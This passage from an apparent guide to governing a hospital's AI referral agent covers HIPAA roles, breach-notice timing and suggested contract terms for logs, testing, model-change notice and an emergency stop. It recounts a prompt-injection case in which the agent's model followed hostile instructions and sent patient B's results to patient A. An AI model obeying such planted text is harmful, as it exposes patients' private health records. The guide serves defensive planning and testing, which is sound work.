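| Helsedirektoratet guidance | Advice | Norwegian health services | Regular security tests, even without changes |

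The AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models. Those models' developers don't know which charts the referral agent can open or who can send it faxes, so their tests can't replace the hospital's own.

### How the duties divide

Four or more organisations may share responsibility for one agent. The table shows a common arrangement in the United States, but legal responsibility depends on who handles PHI and for whom.

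| Organisation | Usual position under HIPAA | What it is best placed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Covered entity | Limit the agent's access, review its activity and notify patients |
| EHR supplier | Business associate, if it handles PHI for the hospital | Enforce limits on each chart and provide access logs |
| Agent supplier | Business associate | Secure the agent, test updates and report incidents |
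| Model developer | Subcontractor, if it receives PHI through the agent supplier | Make the model harder to attack and announce new versions |

The model developer's HIPAA duties vary most. If the hospital runs an open model on its own servers, the developer never receives PHI and probably has no HIPAA duties for that agent. If the agent supplier sends charts to the developer's service, the supplier must have a contract that binds the developer to the Security Rule. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to have its own contract with the developer, so the hospital may have no direct right to the developer's logs or test results.

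In the attack that sent patient B's results to patient A, any of four organisations might have prevented the disclosure. The hospital gave the agent access to every chart, the EHR vendor's system did not limit each task to one patient, the agent supplier allowed free text in messages, and the model developer's model followed the hostile instructions. The hospital still has to make sure that patient B receives a notice, and HIPAA doesn't set out how the four should share the cost.

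Delays can also add up along the chain. A business associate has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the hospital, which may then have another 60 days to notify the patient, for a total of 120. The total can be shorter if the business associate is legally the hospital's agent, meaning someone who acts on its behalf, because the hospital is then treated as knowing what the business associate knows. OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days before it notified Services Australia would have fit within the 60-day limit for a business associate, although HIPAA also forbids unreasonable delay.

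In the US, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

### What the contract must secure

HIPAA sets minimum terms for the contract with the supplier. The supplier must follow the Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to the same terms and report any security incident it becomes aware of. Incidents include attempted attacks, so this duty is broader than the duty to report breaches. The required terms do not include access to the agent's logs, notice of a new model, permission to test or a separate deadline for reporting incidents that are not breaches.

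The hospital should therefore negotiate these terms itself. The periods below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Subject | Suggested term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The hospital can export complete logs at any time, and receives them within 24 hours during an incident. The supplier keeps them for at least a year. | Staff can trace an attack that they discover late |
| Changes | The supplier gives 14 days' notice of a new model, tool or set of instructions, and same-day notice of an emergency fix. The hospital can delay an ordinary update for 30 days. | Staff have time to repeat the stress test |
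| Testing | The hospital or its contractor may attack a test copy, including its connections to agreed outside services. It may share the results with affected suppliers. | Testers know what they may attack |
| Incidents | The supplier telephones a named contact within 24 hours of suspecting an incident that affects the hospital. It sends a monthly summary of blocked attacks. | The hospital can act before all the facts are known |
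| Emergency stop | The hospital can disable the agent at any hour without the supplier's approval. | A night-time attack doesn't continue until the supplier's office opens |
| Subcontractors | The supplier names every company that handles the hospital's data and gets matching terms from each. | A model developer's delay doesn't undo the supplier's promises |

Notice of model changes is especially important when the agent supplier rents its model from another company. The supplier can promise 14 days' notice only if that company gives it enough warning or lets it keep using a fixed version. The hospital should ask the supplier to show how it would meet this deadline.

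Permission to test should cover every system a letter passes through. If the agent supplier agrees but the company that converts faxes to text does not, testers may have to simulate the conversion and could miss a weakness in the real system. The EHR supplier's consent matters for the same reason.

A small hospital may be unable to change a large supplier's standard contract. It could join other hospitals to negotiate, or ask for the supplier's recent test results and a separate written promise to report incidents quickly. If the supplier refuses to provide logs or announce model changes, the hospital would have little basis for letting the agent send messages or book visits on its own.
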